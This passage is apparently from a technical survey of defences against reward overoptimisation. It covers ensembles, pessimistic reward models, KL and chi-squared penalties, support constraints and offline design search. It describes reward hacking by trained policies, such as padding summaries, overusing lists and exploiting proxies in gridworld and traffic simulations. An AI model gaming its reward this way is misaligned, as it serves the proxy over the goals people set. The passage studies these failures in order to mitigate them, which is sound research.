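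Ensembles also worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When the largest proxies were used to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimised model 85.3% of the time with a single proxy, 87.3% with the mean of five proxies that shared pretraining, and 90% with the mean of five pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the proxies' errors. Ensembles also did better under a second judge, a general language model that had not seen those data, but its judgements showed more exploitation in the reinforcement learning runs. The rule for combining scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall, although it slightly beat the mean with small proxies on the summarisation task.

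Even ensembles with separate pretraining rewarded the same tricks:

- A policy trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data had that format.
- A policy trained on summary preferences doubled the length of its summaries and the amount of text copied from the source.
- A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

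Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The straight lines in the leg-length example are the simplest case of this shared error.

The effect of shared errors on an average can be calculated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that if K members have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

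σ² ( 1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K )

If the errors of K ensemble members have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the ensemble is equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent members. In tests on real reward models, four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The formula then implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same limit for accuracy. If each member is right 84% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, the combined accuracy approaches 92% as the ensemble grows, whereas with independent errors it would approach 100%.

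*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes a theoretical case for averaging an ensemble's scores. It proves that gains in the proxy carry over to the true reward when the two are close on the base model's answers, and it derives how fast the ensemble's average converges. However, averaging only helps with errors that cancel out across the ensemble.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the members' scores can detect an error they all share. Suppose five reward models each give 3.0 to a padded answer worth 1.0. The mean and the minimum are 3.0 and the variance is 0, as they would be for a correctly scored answer worth 3.0. Outside evidence, such as a human rating or a checkable result, is needed to tell the two answers apart.

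Their own comparison of rules used grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, which have checkable answers. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer to 12 problems, and choosing by the minimum or with the variance penalty gave 13. The best single model, selected on separate problems, got 9, while perfect selection would have given 44. None of the rules' differences from the mean was statistically significant. Averaged over every possible panel, five models chose slightly better than one and overstated the quality of their choices less. The answers came from a small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so the test had little power to detect differences between the rules.

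Combining different model families has not solved the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average confidence of four language models that a solution was correct. One was the model being trained, and the others were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy on GSM8K rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The experiment used only the mean, so it does not show whether using the minimum would have delayed the decline.

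### Training against the least favourable reward model

An ensemble compares only the few reward models that training produced. Worst-case reward learning searches over every reward model in a class and penalises each for how badly it fits the data. In principle, this can deal with some errors that an ensemble's members share. In Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness data, lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones, so a reward model that scores lists lower might fit nearly as well as one that rewards them. Five ordinary training runs may all fail to produce such a model, but a search for the least favourable model could find it. If the annotators favoured long answers, though, every model that fits their choices will tend to reward length.

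Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, write the idea as a contest between a policy π and a reward model r:

max_π min_r { η ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ) + L(r) }

Here L(r) is the usual loss for predicting which of two answers people preferred, π_ref is the reference policy, and η sets how pessimistic the reward model is. E_π and E_base are averages over answers from the policy and from a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the data. Subtracting the baseline is necessary because preferences only determine differences in reward. For a fixed policy, training the reward model lowers the scores of the policy's answers and raises those of the baseline answers while fitting the data, much as training a conservative objective model does with designs.

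Solving such a contest directly would be difficult for a language model, but the KL penalty makes it much simpler:

1. Swap the order, so that the reward model is chosen first and the policy responds. Liu and colleagues prove that this gives the same policy if the class of reward models is compact and satisfies a form of convexity, as linear models with bounded weights do.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy has a known formula, π_r(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. At this policy, the terms in the outer brackets equal β log Z − E_base[r].
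3. Turn the formula round to express the reward through the policy: r(a) = β log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into β log Z − E_base[r] cancels log Z and leaves −β E_base[log π_r(a)], plus a constant.
4. Substitute the same expression into L(r). Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter there, so log Z cancels again.

What remains is a loss for the policy alone:

L( β log(π/π_ref) ) − ηβ E_base[log π(a)]

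The left-hand term is the loss of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The right-hand term is a supervised loss that raises the probability of the baseline answers. Adding this one standard term to DPO therefore gives the effect of an adversarial reward model. For neural networks the equivalence is only approximate, because they may not meet the convexity condition.

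Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three possible answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b, and the reference policy gives a and b equal probability. The DPO loss is log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β), which reaches its minimum whenever π(b) is 0 and π(a) is not. A policy that gives a half of the time and the worthless answer c the other half therefore minimises the loss. Adding the supervised term −log π(a) leaves one solution, which always gives a. This term would exclude c even if c were the best answer, because the data don't include c.

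In the experiments, the added term slowed the decline that DPO usually causes in the probability of preferred answers. On 150 held-out prompts for each of two models with about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 chose the new method's answers over DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. With a sampling error of about 4 percentage points, neither result is clearly above 50%. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the new method scored 7.38 against DPO's 7.28 with one model and 7.92 against 7.69 with the other. DPO did better in a later test by Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), reported in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, where it won 38.8% of comparisons with human-written summaries and the new method won 34.0%.

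Ensembles can also be combined with DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) derives a reward from each of several trained policies and uses the lowest of these rewards for each answer.

### A pessimistic reward model with and without a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues also start from a contest between a policy and a reward model, but drop the KL penalty and keep the reward model as a separate network. They make the contest tractable by using best-of-n sampling as the policy. By construction, best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer in each sample, so nobody has to train a policy while the reward model is still changing. The reward model minimises

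E_best-of-n[r] − E_ref[r] + w L(r)

where w, set to 10 in the experiments, is the weight on fitting the preferences. Starting from an ordinary reward model, each round of training samples 64 answers per prompt, finds the one with the highest current score, and lowers that score relative to an answer from the reference policy. After this fine-tuning, the reward model predicted the preferences about as well as before. The data had therefore not settled which of the two versions was right.

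The main tests used 1-billion-parameter models and summaries of Reddit posts. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. In best-of-n selection with 16 to 128 samples, summaries chosen by the pessimistic reward model won between 36.6% and 39.2% of comparisons, and those chosen by the ordinary one won between 28.4% and 34.2%. The ordinary model's win rate never fell as n grew, so the pessimistic model's advantage did not come from preventing a decline at large n.

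PPO put both reward models under more pressure. Xu and colleagues trained policies with and without a KL penalty and measured how far each ended up from the reference policy:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a policy far worse than the one before reinforcement learning, which had won 25.6%. The pessimistic reward model did not, and its policy did better without the penalty than with it. A large KL divergence therefore does not by itself indicate exploitation, and a distance penalty can rule out good policies.

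The results are weaker evidence that pessimistic reward models should replace the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The best pessimistic policy had a win rate of 40.8%, against 40.2% for the best policy trained the usual way, and the averages over two random seeds were 41.4% and 40.5%. When the judge compared their summaries directly, it preferred the pessimistic model's 57% of the time. Xu and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, 0.05, so the pessimistic model might have done better with a weaker penalty than with none. The judge was also a language model, and no people checked whether the policy had learned to write summaries that merely appeal to such judges. A separate test on film reviews avoids this problem, because the model that labelled the training data also defined the true objective. There the pessimistic method averaged 96.1% positive sentiment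 over two seeds, against 92.0% for the usual combination, but positive sentiment is a much simpler goal than a good summary.

Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee does not cover the PPO result. It applies to best-of-n policies, and assumes that the class of reward models contains the true one and that the data cover the policy used for comparison. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n from the model it samples, which is 3.2 for n = 64. The unpenalised PPO policy reached a KL divergence of 114, far beyond the policies that the reward model had learned to score lower. It performed well at that distance, but the experiment used small models and one pass through the training data. Longer training could still find answers that the pessimistic model scores too highly.

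## Penalising distance from the data or a reference policy

How well a distance penalty works depends on how fast it grows as the search moves away from familiar behaviour. With only a few candidates, simple formulas give the best policy under each penalty.

### The best policy under each penalty

Suppose a policy p chooses among finitely many answers with proxy scores g(x) and reference probabilities q(x). Under a KL penalty, the best policy maximises

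Σₓ p(x) g(x) − β Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so every answer has the same marginal value ν:

g(x) − β ( log(p(x)/q(x)) + 1 ) = ν

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = q(x) exp(g(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under a chi-squared penalty, the condition is g(x) − 2β (p(x)/q(x) − 1) = ν, and the solution is

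p(x) = q(x) ( 1 + (g(x) − ḡ)/(2β) )

where ḡ is the average proxy score under the reference policy. If the formula is negative for some answer, the best policy never gives that answer, and a different constant replaces ḡ so that the other probabilities still sum to 1.

An answer's probability therefore grows exponentially with its score under KL, but only linearly under chi-squared. The following example is invented, and its numbers come from the two formulas. A mediocre answer has reference probability 0.900 and proxy score 0, a good answer has probability 0.099 and score 1, and an exploit has probability 0.001 and score 10.

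| Penalty | β | Mediocre answer | Good answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| KL | 1 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| KL | 2 | 74.3% | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| KL | 5 | 87.5% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 85.1% | 14.3% | 0.6% |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 41.0% | 54.0% | 5.0% |

The same β has different effects under the two penalties, so it is fairer to compare policies that give the exploit equally often. A KL penalty with β = 2.5 also limits the exploit to 5% of answers, but the policy then gives the good answer only 13% of the time, compared with 54% under chi-squared. Relative to the mediocre answer, KL multiplies the good answer's odds by exp(1/β) and the exploit's by exp(10/β). Any β small enough to strongly favour the good answer therefore favours the exploit far more. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, there may be no β large enough to prevent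 this.

A chi-squared penalty still fails if it is weak enough. At β = 0.0045, the best policy always gives the exploit. The penalty's advantage also depends on the exploit being rare. If the exploit and the good answer swap reference probabilities, chi-squared with β = 1 gives the exploit 54% of the time. If the rare answer were truly worth 10, a penalty that holds its probability to 0.6% would give up nearly all of the available improvement.

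Unlimited training would reach these policies, but an actual run may stop well short of them. In gold-model experiments by Leo Gao and co-workers, a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between distance and true reward.

### What a correlated proxy guarantees

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer chi-squared. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that people choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. It defines a proxy as *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. The paper uses the narrow definition of reward hacking, in which the learned policy's true reward is lower than the reference policy's.

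Let ΔG be a new policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, and ΔF its gain in average true reward. Each is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The theorem is

ΔF ≥ (1/r) ( ΔG − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The new policy must never visit a state–action pair that the reference policy never visits.

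To prove this, we scale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy, which leaves a remainder with variance 1 − r². A policy can raise its proxy score by reaching situations where this remainder is high more often, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

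In the three-answer example, if the exploit's true value is 0 and the other scores are correct, the correlation is 0.68. With β = 1 for both policies, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.025 for the chi-squared policy, and the actual gain is 0.044. For the KL policy, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.088, and the actual loss is 0.087.

Rearranging the bound gives the objective of maximising the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty, but the coefficient falls slowly, from 0.44σ at r = 0.9 to 0.14σ at r = 0.99. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. Estimating that error requires some true rewards for the reference policy's behaviour,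 but not for the optimised policy's.

A policy that raises the bound above zero will beat the reference policy if the estimates of r and χ² are right. But such a policy may not exist. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero. Optimising the objective would then yield the reference policy.

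### Measuring distance over states as well as actions

The usual penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in the same state. The theorem instead uses the *occupancy measure*, the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. Over a long task, the two distances can differ greatly. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of making an irreversible mistake, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.004 per step, but after 100 steps, 87% of the new policy's runs contain the mistake, against 63% of the reference policy's.

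Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general guarantee. For KL, chi-squared and every other divergence of the same family, however the penalty is scaled, there is a problem where some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their diabetes simulation, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

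For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two distances are the same, because the policy does not affect which prompt it receives. The KL versions are also the same when each token counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given partial answer. The two distances can differ when developers train a model over several turns of conversation or with tools, because users and tools then affect what the model sees next.

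Nobody can compute an occupancy measure directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to distinguish one policy's state–action pairs from the other's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs d(s, a), the logarithm of the ratio. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions of each.
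2. Train the discriminator on the two sets.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the current policy's pairs, and subtract (λ/√χ²)(exp(d) − 1) from each proxy reward.
4. Improve the policy on these adjusted rewards with PPO.

The exponential makes the estimate sensitive to a few extreme outputs, so the implementation limits the size of the adjustment and drops the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Without the limit, numerical errors prevented training from finishing.

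### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments where optimising the proxy alone leads to reward hacking:

- *Traffic.* The policy controls a few cars near a motorway junction. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short average commute. The exploit is to stop a car on the slip road for good, so that motorway traffic flows freely.
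- *Pandemic.* The policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- *Glucose.* The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- *Language model.* A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion, and the policy has 1.4 billion.
- *Gridworld.* A robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.

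The reference policies for traffic, pandemic and glucose imitate existing controllers or strategies. The gridworld reference policy is trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added. Only the language-model proxy was learned from data; people wrote the other four by hand.

The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five random seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

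| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 7.32 |
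| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

For KL on states and actions in the gridworld, the table uses 7.32 from the paper's full results. The paper's main comparison lists 6.86, which was obtained with a different coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues also measured distance over states alone. This gave the best pandemic results, −10.24 with KL and −10.68 with chi-squared, but both are still far from the −2.65 of training on the true reward.

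Including states in the penalty made the largest difference in the glucose task. Penalising only actions prevented the collapse but did not improve on the reference policy, while penalising both states and actions closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less there, but chi-squared had a clear advantage in the gridworld and a small one in the traffic task.

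Laidlaw and colleagues chose each coefficient by the true reward it produced, which a user would not have. In the four environments other than the language model, they tried about twice as many coefficients for KL as for chi-squared, so chi-squared's better results there did not come from trying more coefficients. For the language model, they tried nine of each, and the range of coefficients that worked is more informative than the best result. Chi-squared beat the reference policy at all five coefficients tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range. KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08, and at 0.008 its median reward was 12.73, well below the reference policy's.

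The language-model gains were small. When GPT-4o mini compared answers with those of the reference policy, the median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. Across seeds, win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% with chi-squared and from 11.9% to 53.8% with KL, because one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking. The chi-squared runs penalised χ² rather than its square root, so they did not test exactly the objective that the theorem suggests.

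### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues bring the chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which derives the reward from the policy as β log(π/π_ref). Chi-squared alone does not allow this, because the best policy may give some answers a probability of exactly zero, which does not reveal their rewards. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL and chi-squared penalties together. The implied reward becomes

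β ( π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) )

plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Replacing DPO's logarithm with this expression gives *chi-squared preference optimisation*, which is a change of one line of code. The loss also clips the difference between the rewards of the two answers in each pair. The KL part can have any positive weight up to that of the chi-squared part without changing the guarantee.

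If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, whereas KL alone allows a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half in their chi-squared divergence, so their β of 2 penalises chi-squared distance as much as a β of 1 does in the three-answer example.

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With n preference pairs and a well-chosen β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of π*'s by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where

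C = 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref)

In the three-answer example, C is 1.1 for a policy that always gives the mediocre answer and 1,000 for one that always gives the rare answer. Matching the second policy as accurately as the first would take about 900 times as many pairs. DPO instead needs data that cover every policy it could choose.

The proof uses the same inequality as Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. If the learned reward has root-mean-square error ε on the reference policy's answers, its average error on a new policy's answers is at most about ε√(1 + χ²). A penalty of βχ² grows faster than this bound, so subtracting it limits the overestimate to about ε + ε²/β, however far the new policy moves from the reference. The penalty also adds a bias of βC, so β should be neither too large nor too small.

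The guarantee has several conditions:

- The reference policy generated both answers in each pair, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring an answer depends only on the difference in true reward.
- The language model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.
- The implied reward differences stay within a known limit, which clipping can help to enforce.
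- β suits the policy π*. The ideal value depends on C and on true rewards, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from the data. A default proportional to 1/√n works for every π* at once, but the shortfall then grows with C instead of √C.

The bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. It is therefore more useful for showing how the error scales with coverage and data than for predicting how large the error will be in a given project.

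Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a safe answer worth 0.5, which the reference policy gives half the time, and two rare answers with reference probability 1/(2n) each. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but the n training pairs may well contain neither, so training can easily confuse them. Take n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, and suppose that the learned reward swaps their values. From the formulas, the KL policy then gives the worthless answer 96% of the time, while the policy under the combined penalty gives it 0.5% of the time. Tripling β to 0.15 raises the share of safe answers under KL to 94%, but the combined penalty achieves 99% at the original β. A more elaborate construction shows that for some problems no β makes DPO competitive, even with the supervised term that Liu and colleagues add.

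### A critic that separates proposals from data

A design search usually proposes individual designs and has no reference policy to compare them with, so it needs another way to measure how unlike the data a design is. In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) train a *source critic*, a network c(x) that learns to score measured designs high and the search's proposals low. They limit how steeply the critic's output can change, which prevents the gap between the two sets' scores from growing arbitrarily large. The largest average gap possible under this limit is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other.

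The search should then maximise g(x) only among designs whose critic score is at least the average score of the measured designs. This condition is strict, since some measured designs always fail it unless the critic scores them all equally. In the leg-length example, suppose that every proposal is longer than the longest measured leg, 0.5. With a slope limit of 1, the best critic is c(x) = −x, so the condition allows only lengths up to 0.25, the average of the data, and excludes the best measured robot.

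Yao and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty, and the search maximises

g(x) − λ ( E_D[c] − c(x) )

where E_D[c] is the critic's average score on the data. The proxy's weights stay fixed, so the method works with gradient ascent, Bayesian optimisation and other searches. The program retrains the critic after every four batches of proposals, which lets the penalty follow the search into new regions.

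The program also resets λ as the search proceeds, without using the true objective. For each of 200 values, it samples random designs and picks the one where the pulls of the proxy and the critic come closest to cancelling out. That design's penalised proxy score approximates the highest that any design could reach with that λ, and the program chooses the λ with the lowest estimate. By a general result on constrained optimisation, the exact version of this procedure gives the tightest upper limit on the proxy score of any design that meets the condition.

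The random sampling needs a known distribution of plausible designs. For molecules and sequences, Yao and colleagues obtain one by training a variational autoencoder, which maps designs to points that roughly follow a normal distribution. They acknowledge that the method needs more work before it can handle arbitrary design spaces.

In one example from a molecule-design task, the critic kept Bayesian optimisation away from molecules on which the proxy was unreliable. Only 6.7% of the measured molecules contained a carbon ring, and the proxy's typical error was 25.5 for molecules with at least two rings, against 4.6 overall. Without the critic, Bayesian optimisation proposed a molecule with two rings, although rings lower the true score. With the critic, it proposed a long chain without rings that scored 22.1, compared with 11.3 for the best measured molecule. This example was selected, and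 results varied widely between runs. Over ten seeds, the method's single proposals on this task averaged 21.3 with a standard deviation of 33.2, so many runs did much worse.

### Searching within a generative model of the data

Instead of penalising a search, a designer can start from a model that generates realistic designs and shift it towards high scores. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, call their version CbAS. They fit a generative model p₀(x) to the proxy's training designs and aim to sample from

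p(x) ∝ p₀(x) P(score ≥ t | x)

where the proxy supplies the probability that design x scores at least t. A design needs both a high predicted score and a reasonable probability under p₀. The proxy must give a distribution of scores and not just a single number, but the method never uses its gradient, so it suits discrete sequences and existing predictors that the designer cannot differentiate.

Hardly any samples from p₀ reach an ambitious threshold, so CbAS approaches it gradually:

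1. Sample designs from a search model, which starts as a copy of p₀.
2. Set the threshold t at a high percentile of their predicted scores.
3. Weight each sample by P(score ≥ t | x) multiplied by p₀(x)/p_search(x).
4. Retrain the search model on the weighted samples, and repeat.

The ratio in step 3 ties the search to the data by giving little weight to designs that are likely under the current search model but unlikely under p₀. Without the ratio, each round would start from wherever the previous one ended, and many small steps could take the search far from the data.

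CbAS's target distribution is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1, if p₀ is the reference policy and log P(score ≥ t | x) is the proxy reward. CbAS therefore shares the KL penalty's weakness, and its threshold controls the penalty's effective strength. Suppose prediction errors for the three answers are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1 then gives the good answer 26% of the time and the exploit 0.5% of the time, while a threshold of 5 gives the exploit 99.7% of the time. A search that keeps raising its threshold is safe only if exploits are extremely unlikely under p₀.

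Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on protein fluorescence, using a model fitted to real measurements as the true objective. They trained the proxies and p₀ on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the data, so any good design had to improve on the training data. The proxies were a single network and ensembles of 5 and 20. Three methods without a model of the data, including a version of CbAS without the ratio, moved into regions with high predicted fluorescence but poor true fluorescence. CbAS reached the highest true fluorescence, and its designs with higher predicted fluorescence also had higher true fluorescence. The evidence is limited to one simulated task with three runs per proxy. The method also depends on p₀ being reliable. Brookes and colleagues saw no sign of problems with p₀ in their own tests, but they note that other researchers have found generative models that behave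 badly on unfamiliar inputs.

### Barring unseen behaviour without favouring common behaviour

A distance penalty applies to any departure from the reference policy, including a move towards answers that are uncommon but well covered by the reward model's training data. A *support constraint* forbids only behaviour that the data do not contain. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They argue that a KL penalty does not depend on where the reward model is accurate, which makes its strength hard to set and can keep the policy away from good answers that the reward model could have judged correctly.

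Their method estimates b(a|s), the probability that token a follows the text s in the reward model's training data. The reward model keeps its language-model output next to its score, so one network supplies both. A token counts as supported if b(a|s) > 0. During reinforcement learning, the regression target for the estimated future reward Q(s, a) is

- the usual target, if the token is supported
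- the lowest value that any sequence could have, if it is not.

Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge, and that if a policy uses only supported tokens, those tokens get the same values as in ordinary training. Conservative Q-learning, by contrast, changes the values of actions within the data as well. Dai and colleagues' method does not penalise the policy for making a rare supported token common.

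Dai and colleagues tested whether support indicates where a reward model is reliable. They paired answers generated during RLHF with the initial model's answers to the same prompts, then compared the proxy's preferences with a gold model's. The proxy and gold model agreed on 75.9% of pairs in which every token was supported, about the same rate as on ordinary test data. They agreed on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

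How well the constraint works depends on which answers count as supported. A language model assigns every token some probability above zero, so in practice the cut-off has to be a small number above zero. In the three-answer example, the exploit has a probability of 0.001. If the cut-off is higher than that, the exploit is ruled out and the policy can give the good answer every time, which neither distance penalty achieved. With a lower cut-off, the constraint doesn't stop the policy from giving the exploit every time.

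An answer can also be unfamiliar as a whole even when every token in it has support. The policies trained by Eisenstein and colleagues learned to write list-heavy answers, which consist of ordinary tokens in a format that some answers in the preference data already had. A support constraint would allow a policy to use that format in every answer, whereas a distance penalty would at least discourage the increase.

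## Tuning the penalty and a fair baseline without the true objective

Each defence described so far has a setting that controls how cautious it is, such as α for conservative training, λ for an ensemble's discount or β for a distance penalty. In the leg-length example, α = 0.04 stopped the search almost exactly at the best length, but choosing that value required knowing the true objective.

### What counts as tuning offline

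Benchmarks score the final candidates with an *oracle*, a function that stands in for the true objective. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco and colleagues forbid any use of the oracle before that final evaluation, "even for hyperparameter tuning". Once the data set is fixed, researchers can therefore choose the setting with the lowest error on held-out measurements, but they can't run a grid search and keep the setting with the highest oracle score.

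The rule matches real projects, which have no oracle. It also prevents the overrating that comes from selecting the best score, which affects settings as much as candidates. If ten settings are equally good and their scores differ only because of the random seed, the best-looking one will appear about 1.54 standard deviations better than it is. On *Design-Bench*'s Superconductor task, which asks for a chemical formula with a high critical temperature, plain gradient ascent's scores had a standard deviation of 0.024 between runs, so picking the best of ten by oracle score would add about 0.04 without any real improvement. A method with many settings gains more from this selection than a baseline with few.

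Designers may still be able to choose settings using other problems, however. Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, look for validation measures that track the true objective on problems where it is easy to compute, so that designers can rely on the same measures where it is hard to compute.

### Building the plain baseline

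Earlier papers had reported poor results for gradient ascent on an ordinary proxy. Trabucco and colleagues found that, with two changes, it worked reasonably well on most tasks without tuning for each one. As with conservative objective models, they standardise the design variables and the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and multiply the step size by √d, where d is the number of design variables. They take 200 steps from each of the 128 best measured designs, then convert the results back to the original units.

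In this form, the baseline was competitive with much more complex methods on four of the eight tasks. Without standardising, it did 1.4 times worse on Hopper Controller, where a design consists of the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a simulated robot.

When variables have very different scales, a single step size moves some too far and others hardly at all. The scores also differ between tasks, from about 1 for a DNA task to about 800 for Ant, and the proxy's slopes differ with them. Scaling by √d keeps each step in proportion to the spread of the data, because a typical design lies about √d from the average one in standardised units.

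The remaining settings are easier to choose, except for the number of steps. One can choose the network's size and training time by held-out error. The step size should be small enough that each step raises the proxy's prediction, since a drop means the step has overshot. Trabucco and colleagues had no offline criterion for choosing the number of steps, so they used a fixed number.

They also ran gradient ascent on the mean and on the minimum of five plain proxies. A conservative objective model should also have to beat these baselines, because conservative training adds 50 gradient steps to every training round and can easily take more compute than training five ordinary networks.

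### The number of steps is a hidden penalty

A short search stays near its starting point whatever the proxy predicts. If the proxy has a constant slope s, then T steps of size η move the design by ηTs. Maximising the proxy minus an explicit distance penalty (λ/2)(x − x₀)² moves it by s/λ. The two results are identical when

λ = 1/(ηT)

With η = 0.02, a 50-step search is therefore equivalent to a penalty of λ = 1, and a 200-step search to λ = 0.25. The match is only approximate on a curved proxy, but stopping earlier still acts as a stronger penalty.

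The leg-length example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Both proxies below start from the best measured robot, with length 0.5 and true performance 0.75, and use η = 0.02:

| Proxy | Steps | Final leg length | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Plain | 50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain | 200 | 6.50 | −29.25 |
| Conservative, α = 0.04 | 50 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Conservative, α = 0.04 | 200 | 2.55 | −1.42 |

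If we compared the conservative proxy at 50 steps with the plain one at 200, the penalty would appear to give a gain of about 30. The gain is only 1 when both run for 50 steps, and it disappears when the plain search runs for 17, because here the penalty has the same effect as a shorter search.

In the 2021 paper on conservative objective models, Trabucco and colleagues compare their method, run for 50 steps, with baseline results from *Design-Bench*, where gradient ascent runs for 200. The difference in scores therefore reflects the length of the search as well as the penalty. The unequal lengths need not favour the conservative method on every task, since gradient ascent benefits from the extra steps if it is still improving at step 50.

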